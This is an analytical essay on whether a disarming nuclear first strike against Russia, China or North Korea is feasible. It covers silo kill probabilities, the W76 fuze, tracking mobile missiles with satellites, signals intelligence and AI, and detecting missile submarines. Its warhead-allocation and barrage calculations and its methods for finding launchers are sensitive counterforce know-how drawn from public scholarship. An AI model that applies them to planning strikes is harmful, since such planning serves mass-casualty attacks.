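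They wrote that 272 of these warheads, two for each of Russia's 136 silos, could potentially eliminate "essentially all" of the missiles inside. The American military assumes that important Russian silos can withstand at least 10,000 psi, so 86 percent is the better figure for a working warhead's chance of destroying its silo. If 90 percent of the warheads work, about seven silos would survive. Three warheads per silo would reduce that to between one and two, before allowing for any shared errors. The 86 percent figure also undermines Lieber and Press's answer on fratricide, because about one working warhead in seven would explode without destroying its silo.

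American officials have given different accounts of whether the fuze adds a military capability. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, says the refurbished W76 "does not provide new military capabilities". The Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to add any. But Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) found that the Pentagon had said in budget documents that the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability".

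The new fuze's purpose was already public in the 1990s. The Energy Department said in a 1997 plan, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze Big Effect*, that the fuze would let the W76 take advantage of the Trident II's accuracy. That year Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the navy's missile programme, wrote that the existing warhead could threaten only "urban industrial targets" because of its fuze. The British government, whose submarines also carry the Trident, said the new fuze replaced one that was becoming obsolete and did not change the warhead's destructive power.

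These statements can be reconciled. The new fuze does not make the explosion larger, and the United States could already destroy hardened targets from submarines because the W88 had a similar fuze. But the navy had only about 400 W88s, and it planned to give the new fuze to about 1,600 W76s. For an attacker that needs three or four warheads per silo, the increase in the number of capable warheads matters more than whether the capability was new.

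It also frees the W88s for other targets, such as deeply buried command posts. The Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization* reached the same conclusion.

### More silos and more warheads

Destroying the 18 or so silos that China had in 2006 would have taken few American warheads. Satellite images released in 2021 showed three large new silo complexes in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia (Wieninger, 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has also been digging new silos for the liquid-fuelled DF-5. China has built more than 300 silos since about 2020, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Biden's 'new' nuclear strategy and the super-fuse that sets it off*.

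Two warheads of the kind in the first example, aimed at each of 300 Chinese silos, would leave about five standing. Three per silo would give a 54 percent chance of destroying them all. Four per silo would raise that to about 93 percent but would take 1,200 warheads. In 2017 the United States had about 890 warheads deployed on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles, so an attack of that size would have left almost none of these for Russia.

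Attacking both countries at once would be harder. If Russia still has about 136 silos, aiming three warheads at every Russian and Chinese silo would take 1,308 warheads, slightly more than all those deployed on U.S. missiles in 2017. None would be left for mobile launchers, submarine bases or command posts. Bombers carry additional weapons, but NRDC judged that they and their cruise missiles would be too slow to reach the silos before the missiles were launched.

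An attacker that cannot tell which Chinese silos are empty has to destroy them all. If each full silo holds a missile with one warhead, the attacker also uses three or four warheads to destroy one. Bunn and Tsipis thought an exchange like this would disarm the attacker faster than the victim. That would discourage a government that wanted to have more weapons left than its opponent, but it would matter less to one that believed it could escape retaliation altogether.

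The United States has more warheads than it deploys. In 2017 its submarine missiles carried an average of four or five W76 warheads each but had room for eight, and hundreds of spares were in storage. Loading the missiles fully would roughly double the number of warheads at sea. The main legal obstacle was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Obama administration had accepted that limit, which AEI's *To Deter and Assure* calls the lowest number acceptable to Congress. The treaty expired in February 2026.

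With the extra warheads, the United States could assign four to every Russian and Chinese silo and have some left over. Crews would have to load the warheads in port, one missile at a time, so the United States could not add them quickly in a crisis.

China's force is also growing. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China's deliverable warheads to double within a few years, from about 350 to 700, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. An attacker that wants to be confident of destroying every silo needs another 30 or 40 warheads for every ten silos China adds.

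## Could mobile missiles be found in time?

In 2006 Russia had more ICBMs on mobile launchers than in silos. Lieber and Press's simulated attack destroyed all the mobile missiles because it caught them in their garrisons, where an attacker could aim at them as if they were fixed. Once a launcher has left its garrison, even a very accurate warhead is useless unless the attacker knows where the launcher has gone.

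### From a sighting to an explosion

To destroy a launcher in the field, an attacker has to detect a vehicle and identify it as a missile launcher rather than a fuel tanker or a decoy. The attacker then has to track the vehicle, or check on it often enough not to lose it, and hit it before it drives out of range of the explosion. The attacker must do this for every launcher at roughly the same time, because the first explosions would warn the other crews.

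The time between sightings matters because the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of that time. At 40 kilometres per hour, a launcher could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes and about 5,000 after an hour. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. Attacking the whole area, which planners call a barrage, would then take about 11 warheads after 15 minutes and 178 after an hour. In practice it would take about a fifth more, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

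The delay includes the time needed to aim the missile and the warhead's flight, which takes about 15 minutes from a nearby submarine and 30 from the United States. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis which found that better procedures could let the US Air Force retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. The table below uses that figure for both submarine-launched and land-based missiles.

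| Time since the last sighting | Distance the launcher could travel | Warheads needed in open country | Warheads needed along one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (submarine missile, already aimed) | 10 km | 11 | 4 |
| 27 minutes (submarine missile, after retargeting) | 18 km | 36 | 6 |
| 42 minutes (ICBM, after retargeting) | 28 km | 87 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 178 | 14 |

The last column assumes that the launcher stays on a single road with no junctions and could have driven in either direction. With a 27-minute delay, the attacker would need 1,440 warheads against 40 launchers in open country but only 240 against launchers on roads. The United States had about 890 warheads deployed on submarines in 2017, so the attack is possible only if the launchers have few routes available. Long and Green think this is often true. Russia's SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons with its launcher, so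 only some roads can carry it, and it moves much more slowly off them. Real road networks have junctions, so the number of warheads needed would fall somewhere between the two columns.

The United States cannot easily correct the aim of a missile after launch. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance. An enemy might jam or falsify such signals, and a weapon that can receive them gives hackers a way in. A bomber crew could search for a mobile launcher, but the bomber would take hours to arrive and would have to get past air defences.

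The attacker also has to find every launcher. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 40 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will miss two on average and has only a 13 percent chance of finding them all. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 40, it would need a 99.7 percent chance of finding each one. After detecting a launcher, the attacker must still identify, track and strike it. If each of these four steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, the chance of destroying all 40 launchers is about 4 percent.

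Independence is a strong assumption here. If one broken code revealed the position of every launcher, and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of having broken it, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of locating all 40 launchers and a 5 percent chance of locating none. Complete success would be much more likely than if each launcher had to be located independently, but a failure would be much worse.

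### What the United States learned to track

Long and Green argue that scholars have badly overstated how hard it is to find mobile missiles. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 mobile missile in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and codebreaking agency, the United States had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Against 40 launchers, that would leave 10 to 20, so the requirement was to limit damage, not to disarm the Soviet Union.

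The Americans relied heavily on intercepted radio signals. A mobile ICBM travels with a command vehicle, a supply truck, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews have to talk to each other and to headquarters. By comparing the same transmission as received by several satellites, analysts could place the transmitter within an area several kilometres across. Decoding the message could be more useful, because once analysts knew which place each name in the crews' reports referred to, a single report might give a launcher's exact position.

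It is still secret how well this worked. Censors removed two pages about mobile missiles from the NSA history. Long and Green rely partly on a Russian officer who cited Western press reports that the United States had used radio traffic to locate the SS-24, a missile carried by train. They also cite the intelligence historian Matthew Aid, who believed that the NSA had intercepted communications from both the SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25.

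Based on the evidence, the United States could probably find some Soviet launchers some of the time. The Pentagon planned to track them continuously with an extremely expensive stealth drone that would have flown over the Soviet Union, but it cancelled the drone when the Cold War ended, without ever fielding it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

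Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that the United States had hardly studied the Scud force beforehand and did not know its launch sites or hiding places. Pilots also had to hit the launchers with conventional bombs, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss a launcher by kilometres and still destroy it. An SS-25 is more than twice as heavy as a Scud, which makes it easier to see and harder to move. Because the Scuds carried conventional warheads, commanders were also unwilling to risk many aircraft to destroy them.

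These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as a test of nuclear counterforce, but another of Long and Green's arguments is weaker. Iraqi crews used couriers and telephone lines to avoid interception, and they think a nuclear force would find these methods too slow and too easy to cut off. That is certainly true for a country that wants to fire within minutes. But China traditionally planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, and a force with that plan can wait longer for its orders.

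American sensors have improved greatly since 1991. The RQ-170, a stealth drone whose existence became public in 2009, has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in December 2011. In Iraq, the United States combined signals from antennas on the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate people making phone calls. Special forces or aircraft can also plant sensors, disguised as rocks, that detect passing vehicles and report them by satellite.

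Long and Green are less sure that anyone could hide tracking devices on the launchers themselves. They suggested that a stealth drone might reach western China from Afghanistan by crossing northern Pakistan, but American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

### North Korea as the easiest case

In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover, and concluded that the country's mobile missiles were vulnerable to detection and attack. Ludvik calls the analysis impressive but notes that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia is about 140 times. North Korea also has limited air defences and long coastlines, so drones could watch much of it from over the sea.

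Even in North Korea, covering the roads would not be enough to find every launcher. CSIS, a Washington research group, describes missile bases spread along narrow, dead-end mountain valleys, with launchers, missiles and warheads kept in networks of underground facilities. A sensor watching the roads will detect a launcher only after it comes out. If the crew can drive a few kilometres, fire and return, the launcher may be back underground before the attacker's missile arrives. But the valleys also help an attacker that knows about the base, because there may be only one road out.

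It is also unclear how many launchers there are, so an attacker could not be sure it had found them all. *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, questions a low official American estimate of the number of North Korean ICBMs in service. It cites about 17 to 21 launchers that appear to be complete and at least 27 more that appear to be in production. The estimate could still be right if many launchers lack missiles or warheads.

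A year later, 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counted more than 200 mobile launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. These missiles cannot reach the American mainland, but they could reach South Korea, and some could reach Japan. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each of 200 launchers would miss ten on average and might not know which of those ten carried nuclear warheads.

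### Watching a large country from space

To find mobile missiles deep inside Russia or China, an attacker would have to rely mostly on satellites. Commercial satellite cameras can now photograph the same place several times a day, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate that the cameras can therefore see the ground only about 30 percent of the time. Using weather records for 2021, they found that cameras could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases all at once for only 64 hours that year. They conclude that even continuous coverage by satellite cameras should not seriously threaten a large country's nuclear forces.

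Radar works at night and through cloud. An imaging radar takes detailed pictures of the ground, while a moving-target radar detects vehicles by how their motion changes the frequency of the echo. An attacker needs both, because a moving-target radar cannot see a launcher once it stops, and an imaging radar cannot easily follow one that is driving.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, plus about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have photographed a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. Photographing an area 75 percent of the time would have taken 88 satellites,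 with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

Much cheaper satellites have since appeared, but the cost of searching each square kilometre has fallen much less than the price per satellite. ICEYE, a Finnish company, has launched 18 radar satellites, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5–10 million. Their pictures can be sharper than those of the 2007 design, but each satellite can search only about a hundredth as much ground in the same time. Matching the search capacity of the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, costing $44–88 billion excluding launch costs.

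An attacker would still gain from having many small satellites, because they pass over more often and are harder to destroy. Having thousands of them is no longer an absurd idea. By April 2024 SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites in orbit, each built for only about $250,000. If radar satellites became nearly that cheap, cost would no longer be the main obstacle. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage.

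Li Bin, a Chinese physicist, concluded that American efforts to track China's mobile missiles with radar satellites were uncertain at best. Long and Green do not dispute his specific analysis but answer that it leaves out intercepted signals, ground sensors and stealth drones. They are right that an attacker would combine these with satellites. But the other sources are least dependable in China's interior, where drones have to cross defended airspace and someone has to plant the ground sensors. Gaps in satellite coverage therefore matter most there, which is where Li's argument applies.

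### Tunnels, decoys and radio silence

The attacker's task also depends on the alert level. Suppose 40 launchers share eight garrisons. In peacetime, the attacker has only eight known places to hit. If half the launchers leave, it must find 20 vehicles. With a 95 percent chance of finding each one, it has a 36 percent chance of finding them all. If every launcher leaves, the chance of finding them all falls to 13 percent.

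Moving the launchers out of their bases may be the most dangerous moment. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites can help an attacker without following launchers continuously. Merely detecting crews as they prepare to leave could add to the pressure to strike early that Blair and Chen recognized in Russia's case.

When Wu was writing in 2013, Chinese missiles had to launch from surveyed sites. An attacker could also target these fixed sites instead of searching for moving vehicles. In theory, destroying all the sites could make the missiles useless even if they were intact. The defender could respond by surveying many more sites than it needs, which is probably cheaper than building more missiles.

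Hiding a launcher among ordinary traffic may work better than building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union began developing a mobile ICBM that would travel in a vehicle that looked just like a common lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. According to Fetter and Sankaran, even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

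Disguise makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 40 launchers drive among 200,000 lorries, and the attacker's software mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. The software would still produce 200 false alarms, five for every real launcher. At six warheads per target, the attacker would fire 1,200 warheads at ordinary lorries. The attacker could set the software to raise fewer alarms, but then it would miss more real launchers.

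Defenders can also make launchers harder to detect by jamming radars, coating the launchers in radar-absorbing material, and sending radio messages in very short bursts. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one, and generative AI could make the fake messages hard to tell from real ones. Each measure has drawbacks. A crew that stays silent is slower to receive the order to fire, and a launcher that stays in a tunnel is safe only if the attacker has not found the tunnel.

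### What AI adds

The most obvious benefit of AI is speed. Software could search every image from thousands of satellites within minutes, which no staff of human analysts could do, and send only the likely launchers to a human. If this cut ten minutes from the 42-minute delay in the table, the number of warheads needed per launcher in open country would fall from 87 to about 51. Faster analysis cannot shorten the missile's flight, so even if a submarine fired with no delay, the launcher would have 15 minutes to move before the missile arrived.

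AI can also combine different kinds of evidence. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes using radar to find a suspicious object and then a satellite camera to tell whether it is a launcher, a supply vehicle or a decoy. Software could direct the camera to the right place almost immediately and check the result against intercepted signals. But the camera cannot confirm anything at night or under cloud, so the attacker would have to wait or rely on the radar and signals, which are less certain.

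Predicting a launcher's movements could help an attacker more than acting faster. If software could forecast where a launcher would be in 15 or 30 minutes, the attacker could aim ahead of it. Press writes that drones and other sensors now supply continuous data from which analysts can learn how an enemy's forces usually operate. A launcher that always uses the same few roads and stops at the same clearings would be much easier to hit than one that could be anywhere within 20 kilometres. But the forecast depends on crews behaving in war as they do on exercises.

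The defender has some control over what the attacker's software learns. Fetter and Sankaran warn that countries may not practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker could not be confident that its software would recognize launchers in a war. The attacker might learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but would have little chance to do so just before a nuclear war. The defender could also mislead the software, for example by exercising with launchers that look or sound different from the ones it would use in war.

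Press thinks this underrates machine learning. He concedes that early systems were easy to fool, but argues that the technology is designed to find faint patterns in noisy data and will improve with more data and faster processors. It might identify a disguised launcher by how it turns, or by the guards that follow it at a constant distance. He refers readers who doubt this to Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which examines whether AI could be equally effective for deception. Press adds that even the sceptics accept that commanders will be less confident that their own forces can survive.

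That last point is plausible, because the defender cannot test its decoys against the attacker's actual software. But the attacker has the same problem with the defender's hidden decoys, and it has more to lose from being wrong. Software that found 38 of 40 launchers would be performing very well, but it would still leave two missiles to retaliate. AI would make a disarming strike possible only if it improved detection more than deception, and by enough to eliminate almost every miss.

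Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who also wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, reach a similar conclusion. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their argument, they accept that AI could plausibly recognize the patterns of mobile missiles in satellite images. But the defender can respond with decoys, camouflage, tunnels and movement at night, or by attacking the satellites. Destroying them could blind the attacker at the critical moment, but in a crisis it might also look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

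### What anyone has demonstrated

The public demonstrations so far involve much easier targets than hidden missiles. In early March 2026, FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that the Chinese company MizarVision was publishing satellite images of American warships and aircraft in the war against Iran. Iran later attacked some of the bases and other targets in the images. A private company can now do in days what once required a government intelligence agency. But ships and parked aircraft are large and mostly in the open, and Iran did not need to destroy all of them.

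American officers now worry about their own launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, leaves open whether the mobile missile launchers of new US Army and Marine Corps units could survive against China, and thinks disrupting Chinese surveillance may be crucial. Those units would have to operate within reach of Chinese forces, so they are more exposed than a Chinese ICBM deep inland. They also carry conventional missiles, and in a conventional war it could be enough for China to destroy most of the launchers.

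Experts disagree about whether nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable to attack. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concludes that the United States and others have a growing ability to attack nuclear forces, even mobile ones. Charles Glaser's *The end of MAD? Technological innovation and the future of nuclear retaliatory capabilities* (2025) introduces studies on the vulnerability of mobile missiles, submarines and command systems. He writes that the studies together suggest American prospects for damage limitation against major powers are "poor and declining".

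The two conclusions are partly compatible, since the United States could get better at finding launchers while Russia and China get better at hiding them or build more. In their summary for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press call finding concealed forces, especially mobile ones, "a major challenge", and they expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep their forces safe. Their stronger claim is that weaker countries will struggle to do so.

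An earlier paper, *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017), modelled nuclear exchanges between the United States and China and similarly found that each remained vulnerable to the other, although the United States might be able to reduce its risk under some conditions.

The most ambitious forecasts depend on AI that does more than analyse images. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, explains that the necessary surveillance satellites use known technology but are too expensive or too slow to deploy in the numbers required. AI could change that by speeding up military research and making large space projects much cheaper.

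This is a reasonable account of what would have to change, since cost made the large radar networks of 2007 impractical. But a country would still have to build and launch the satellites, and its rivals could watch. Russia or China could use that time to add launchers, tunnels and decoys, or to prepare to attack the satellites. The forecast therefore holds only if one country can build a nearly complete surveillance network, and learn to use it, before its rivals can respond.

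## Could missile submarines be found?

The cameras and radars used to search for mobile launchers are of little use against a submerged submarine, because radio waves fade within metres of the sea surface and light reaches a couple of hundred metres at most, even in clear water. Sound travels much further, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening. But a missile submarine on patrol moves slowly, makes very little noise and may be anywhere in an area larger than most countries.

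A missile submarine in port is an easy target because satellites can photograph it at its pier. The number at sea on the day of the attack therefore matters most to an attacker.

### The dispute over Russia's patrols

Lieber and Press could assume that nearly all of Russia's missile submarines were in port because patrols had almost stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Submarine Patrols* (2005), which draws on US Navy figures, counts around 60 missile submarine patrols in 1988, fewer than 20 in 1993 and none in 2002. The US Navy refused to define a patrol, so the figures may leave out shorter trips close to base.

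Podvig objected on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), that the Russian and American navies had entirely different missions, and that the Russian fleet had been doing quite well by its own more modest standards. Lieber and Press correctly answered that a fleet at the dock was vulnerable whatever its standards.

In September 2006 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that five missile submarines were at sea, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported. If Russia had nine, as Lieber and Press thought, that was more than half the fleet. But the US Navy counted only five patrols in all of 2006, so the Federation of American Scientists concluded that Russia had sent them all out at about the same time. Russia may have had no missile submarines at sea for much of the year.

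Blair and Chen objected that the model also counted as lost any submarine that did go to sea. They accepted that Russian submarines were presumably much easier to track than during the Cold War, and that the United States might be able to sink a single one on patrol, but they found little public evidence of a recent breakthrough in tracking. Their objection is fair, though navies keep such breakthroughs secret for as long as they can.

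### How navies hunt submarines

A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller each produce steady tones, which passive sonar detects by listening. Computers can split the sound of the sea into narrow frequency bands so that a faint tone stands out from the noise around it. Low tones carry furthest, and in the 1950s the US Navy began laying lines of microphones on the seabed to pick them up. An early line had 40 microphones along about 300 metres of cable. This network, called SOSUS, could detect the loud submarines of the 1960s from hundreds of kilometres away.

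SOSUS gave only a rough position for a submarine. An aircraft then had to narrow it down by dropping floating microphones, or an attack submarine had to approach from behind, where the target's crew hears least, and follow it.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine usually hears the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, because the echo is far weaker by the time it returns. The crew then has time to turn away and knows roughly where the hunter is.

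The United States used these methods with great success for about two decades. According to *U.S. Submarines Keep Vigilant Watch on Soviet Strategic Missile Submarines*, reconnaissance satellites spotted Soviet boats preparing to leave port. Seabed microphones off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain then tracked the boats and guided American attack submarines towards them. Some American crews followed a missile boat for its entire patrol.

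Early Soviet missile submarines had to patrol within reach of the American forces hunting them because their missiles had short ranges. The first generation carried missiles with a range of 1,400 kilometres, so they patrolled about 300 kilometres off the American coast. Their successors carried missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres and could stay further out. Usually only four or five of these were on patrol off the two coasts at any time. Every boat from the Soviet northern bases had to pass the microphones to reach its patrol area.

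*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* calls the American record against submarines important and under-appreciated. That is reasonable for the years up to the mid-1970s, but it does not establish that the navy could have sunk every submarine at once. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have".

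From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed submarines that could hit the United States with missiles from the Barents Sea, so the submarines no longer had to pass the SOSUS microphones. The Soviet navy could protect them there with ships, aircraft and attack submarines, in what Western officers called a bastion. Soviet designers also built quieter boats. By the mid-1980s the best Soviet attack submarines could pass SOSUS undetected, and keeping contact with one could occupy a large part of the American fleet. The missile submarines were still louder, but the shallow northern seas made them harder to hear.

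The US Navy planned to go into the bastions after Soviet missile submarines, and Navy Secretary John Lehman said so publicly in 1985. American officers had expected to win easily, but a senior intelligence official quoted in an account on the Submarine Force Museum's website said that information from secret sources later changed the officers' minds. The navy learned that there would be "more holes in our submarines than we originally thought" and rewrote its war plan.

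Even if the plan had worked, it would not have been a disarming strike, which requires sinking every missile submarine within minutes of the first explosion on land. American submarines would have sunk the Soviet boats one at a time during a conventional war that might have lasted 30 to 60 days. That could have limited the damage from a later nuclear exchange, but the Soviet Union would have known it was losing its submarines and could have fired its remaining missiles.

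### Will the oceans become transparent?

Every few years, someone predicts that submarines will soon be unable to hide. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015), Bryan Clark, a former submariner, said that low-frequency sonar, flashing lights and powerful computers were making submarines much easier to detect. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that staying hidden may become an "insuperable" task in the 2050s.

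The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a scenario in which thousands of underwater drones detect and shadow submarines. Whether thousands would be enough depends on each drone's detection range. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres. With a range of 20 kilometres, about 1,100 drones would cover it. At five kilometres it would take about 18,000, and at one kilometre about 450,000, before allowing for overlap between their detection areas.

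The shorter detection distances are more realistic for a modern submarine moving slowly. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew hearing the other.

Even if each of 18,000 drones mistook a whale or a fishing boat for a submarine only once a month, the network would produce 600 false alarms a day. A drone also has trouble reporting what it hears, because it must surface to use its radio or send a slow message by sound, and the submarine keeps moving in the meantime. If the submarine travels at ten kilometres per hour and a nuclear explosion could sink it from three kilometres away, a barrage like the one against mobile launchers would take about 11 warheads after one hour and 400 after six.

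Small drones could not easily follow a submarine either, since most are slower than a submarine and would run out of power long before its patrol ended. They would be most useful outside a base or in a narrow strait, where submarines have to pass close by. But the defender's ships would be looking for drones there, and could remove them or make enough noise to mask the sound of the submarines.

Magnetic sensors detect how a steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect a submarine ten times further away. Aircraft sensors now work at roughly a kilometre. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres per hour and covering a kilometre on each side would need about 73 days to search the Barents Sea once. Ten times the range would cut that to about a week, but a sensor that sensitive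 would also pick up waves, iron-bearing rock and solar storms. A submarine can also dive deeper to increase its distance from the aircraft, and its navy can reduce the hull's magnetism before it sails.

Satellites can search far larger areas, but mostly at the surface. A submarine moving fast at shallow depth leaves a faint pattern in the water above it, which radar might pick out in a calm sea. Wind, currents and ordinary ships make similar patterns, and the submarine can avoid leaving one by slowing down and going deeper. Lasers reach deeper than radar, but clouds block them and a submarine can usually dive below their range.

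Low-frequency active sonar is a more serious threat, since making a submarine quieter doesn't weaken its echo. In deep water it can detect a submarine tens of kilometres away, and sometimes more than 100. In shallow water, echoes from rocks, wrecks and the seabed can hide the submarine's echo. Using active sonar would also reveal the search to every submarine in the area, which could undermine a surprise attack.

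AI could help most with passive sonar, by picking out fainter sounds and rejecting more false alarms. If software could recognize a signal a quarter as strong as before, and sound spread evenly in all directions, each drone could detect a submarine twice as far away. The Barents Sea would then need about 4,500 drones instead of 18,000. But a submarine that cut its noise to a quarter would cancel the gain, and its navy could use the same software to find which machine on board was making it detectable. The US Navy similarly used SOSUS during the Cold War to discover unwanted sounds from its own boats.

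Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* reviews quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI-assisted passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement. It concludes that none of these technologies seriously threatens today's survivable fleets in the near term. That conclusion doesn't settle what will happen by the 2050s, and it has little bearing on fleets that are already easy to track.

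### The Russian and Chinese fleets in 2026

*Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (Cote, 2019) argues that whether missile submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. Russia and China illustrate this. The Russian figures below come mainly from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), and the Chinese ones from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

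| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines in service | 13 (eight Borei, five older Delta IV) | 6 (Type 094) |
| Usually under repair or refit | About two | At least one |
| Missiles per boat | 16 | 12 |
| Warheads per boat | About 64 | At least 12, if armed |
| Missile range | About 8,300 km (Delta IV) | 7,200 km (JL-2) or about 10,000 km (JL-3) |
| Likely wartime waters | Barents Sea and waters around Kamchatka | South China Sea or Bohai Sea |

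Russia's newer boats are much quieter than those it had in 2006. Four more are under construction, though each has taken about eight years to build. Russian patrols recovered somewhat, to ten in 2008, before falling to five in 2012. More recent sightings are scattered. In September 2025, for example, Japan's navy spotted a Borei-class submarine in the strait between Japan and the Russian island of Sakhalin.

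Most Russian missile submarines are based close to their patrol areas. Army Recognition's *Russia deploys two-thirds of its nuclear submarine force in Arctic* reports that seven are based on the Kola Peninsula, less than 24 hours from their patrol areas in the Barents Sea. They can fire at the United States from those areas or even from the pier, but a submarine that relies on firing from the pier must launch before the attacker's warheads arrive.

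China's submarines are much easier to hear. By one estimate, the first Type 094s were about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian missile boats. If that means sound power, and the sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sensor could detect one from ten times as far away. An attacker could then cover the same area with a hundredth as many sensors. The later boats are probably quieter.

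The Pentagon says China began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021, which seems to mean that one boat is at sea for much of the year. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four missile submarines at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard in the north, which accounted for the whole fleet. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies also counts a seventh and an eighth Type 094, launched by the end of 2025, but a newly launched boat can take a long time to enter service.

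China has dug a submarine tunnel at its Hainan base. The tunnel hides the submarines from satellites, but an attacker could target its entrance. American, Japanese, Australian and British forces try to track the submarines when they leave. It is unclear whether China lets the submarines carry nuclear warheads in peacetime.

A Chinese submarine armed with the older JL-2 missile has to sail far into the Pacific to hit the mainland United States. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* doubts that the Type 094 could reliably get through the straits on the way undetected. The Pentagon says China has probably begun fitting the longer-range JL-3 to these boats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculates that the JL-3 could reach the northwestern United States from the Bohai Sea but not from the South China Sea.

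That may already be out of date. On 6 July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile, which RUSI presumes was a JL-3, about 7,500 kilometres. If it flew on an unusually high path, as test missiles often do, its full range could be closer to 15,000 kilometres. Seattle is about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan, so a modest increase over the published range would let China's submarines threaten the American mainland from the South China Sea, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them. A quieter submarine, the Type 096, is due to follow, but its construction has been delayed.

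An attacker also has to find every submarine at sea. If it has a 90 percent chance of locating each one at the moment of the strike, and the chances are independent, its chance of finding them all is 90 percent for one Chinese submarine, 66 percent for four Russian submarines and 39 percent for nine. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all nine, it would need an almost 99 percent chance of locating each one.

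Following nine boats continuously would also take 27 attack submarines, if a navy needs three to keep one on station. That is more than half of the roughly 50 that the United States has. The crews following the Russian boats would have to receive the order to fire while submerged, and their torpedoes would have to arrive at about the same time as the missiles aimed at silos and garrisons. One Russian boat that escaped could fire about 64 warheads, roughly the number that 21 of Russia's main mobile missiles carry.

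## How much retaliation deters, and what superiority buys

A first strike that would probably succeed might still leave a few weapons for retaliation. The 2006 critics thought this small chance was enough to stop any American president from attacking. They also doubted that the United States could use its nuclear superiority to win disputes without attacking.

### One surviving weapon

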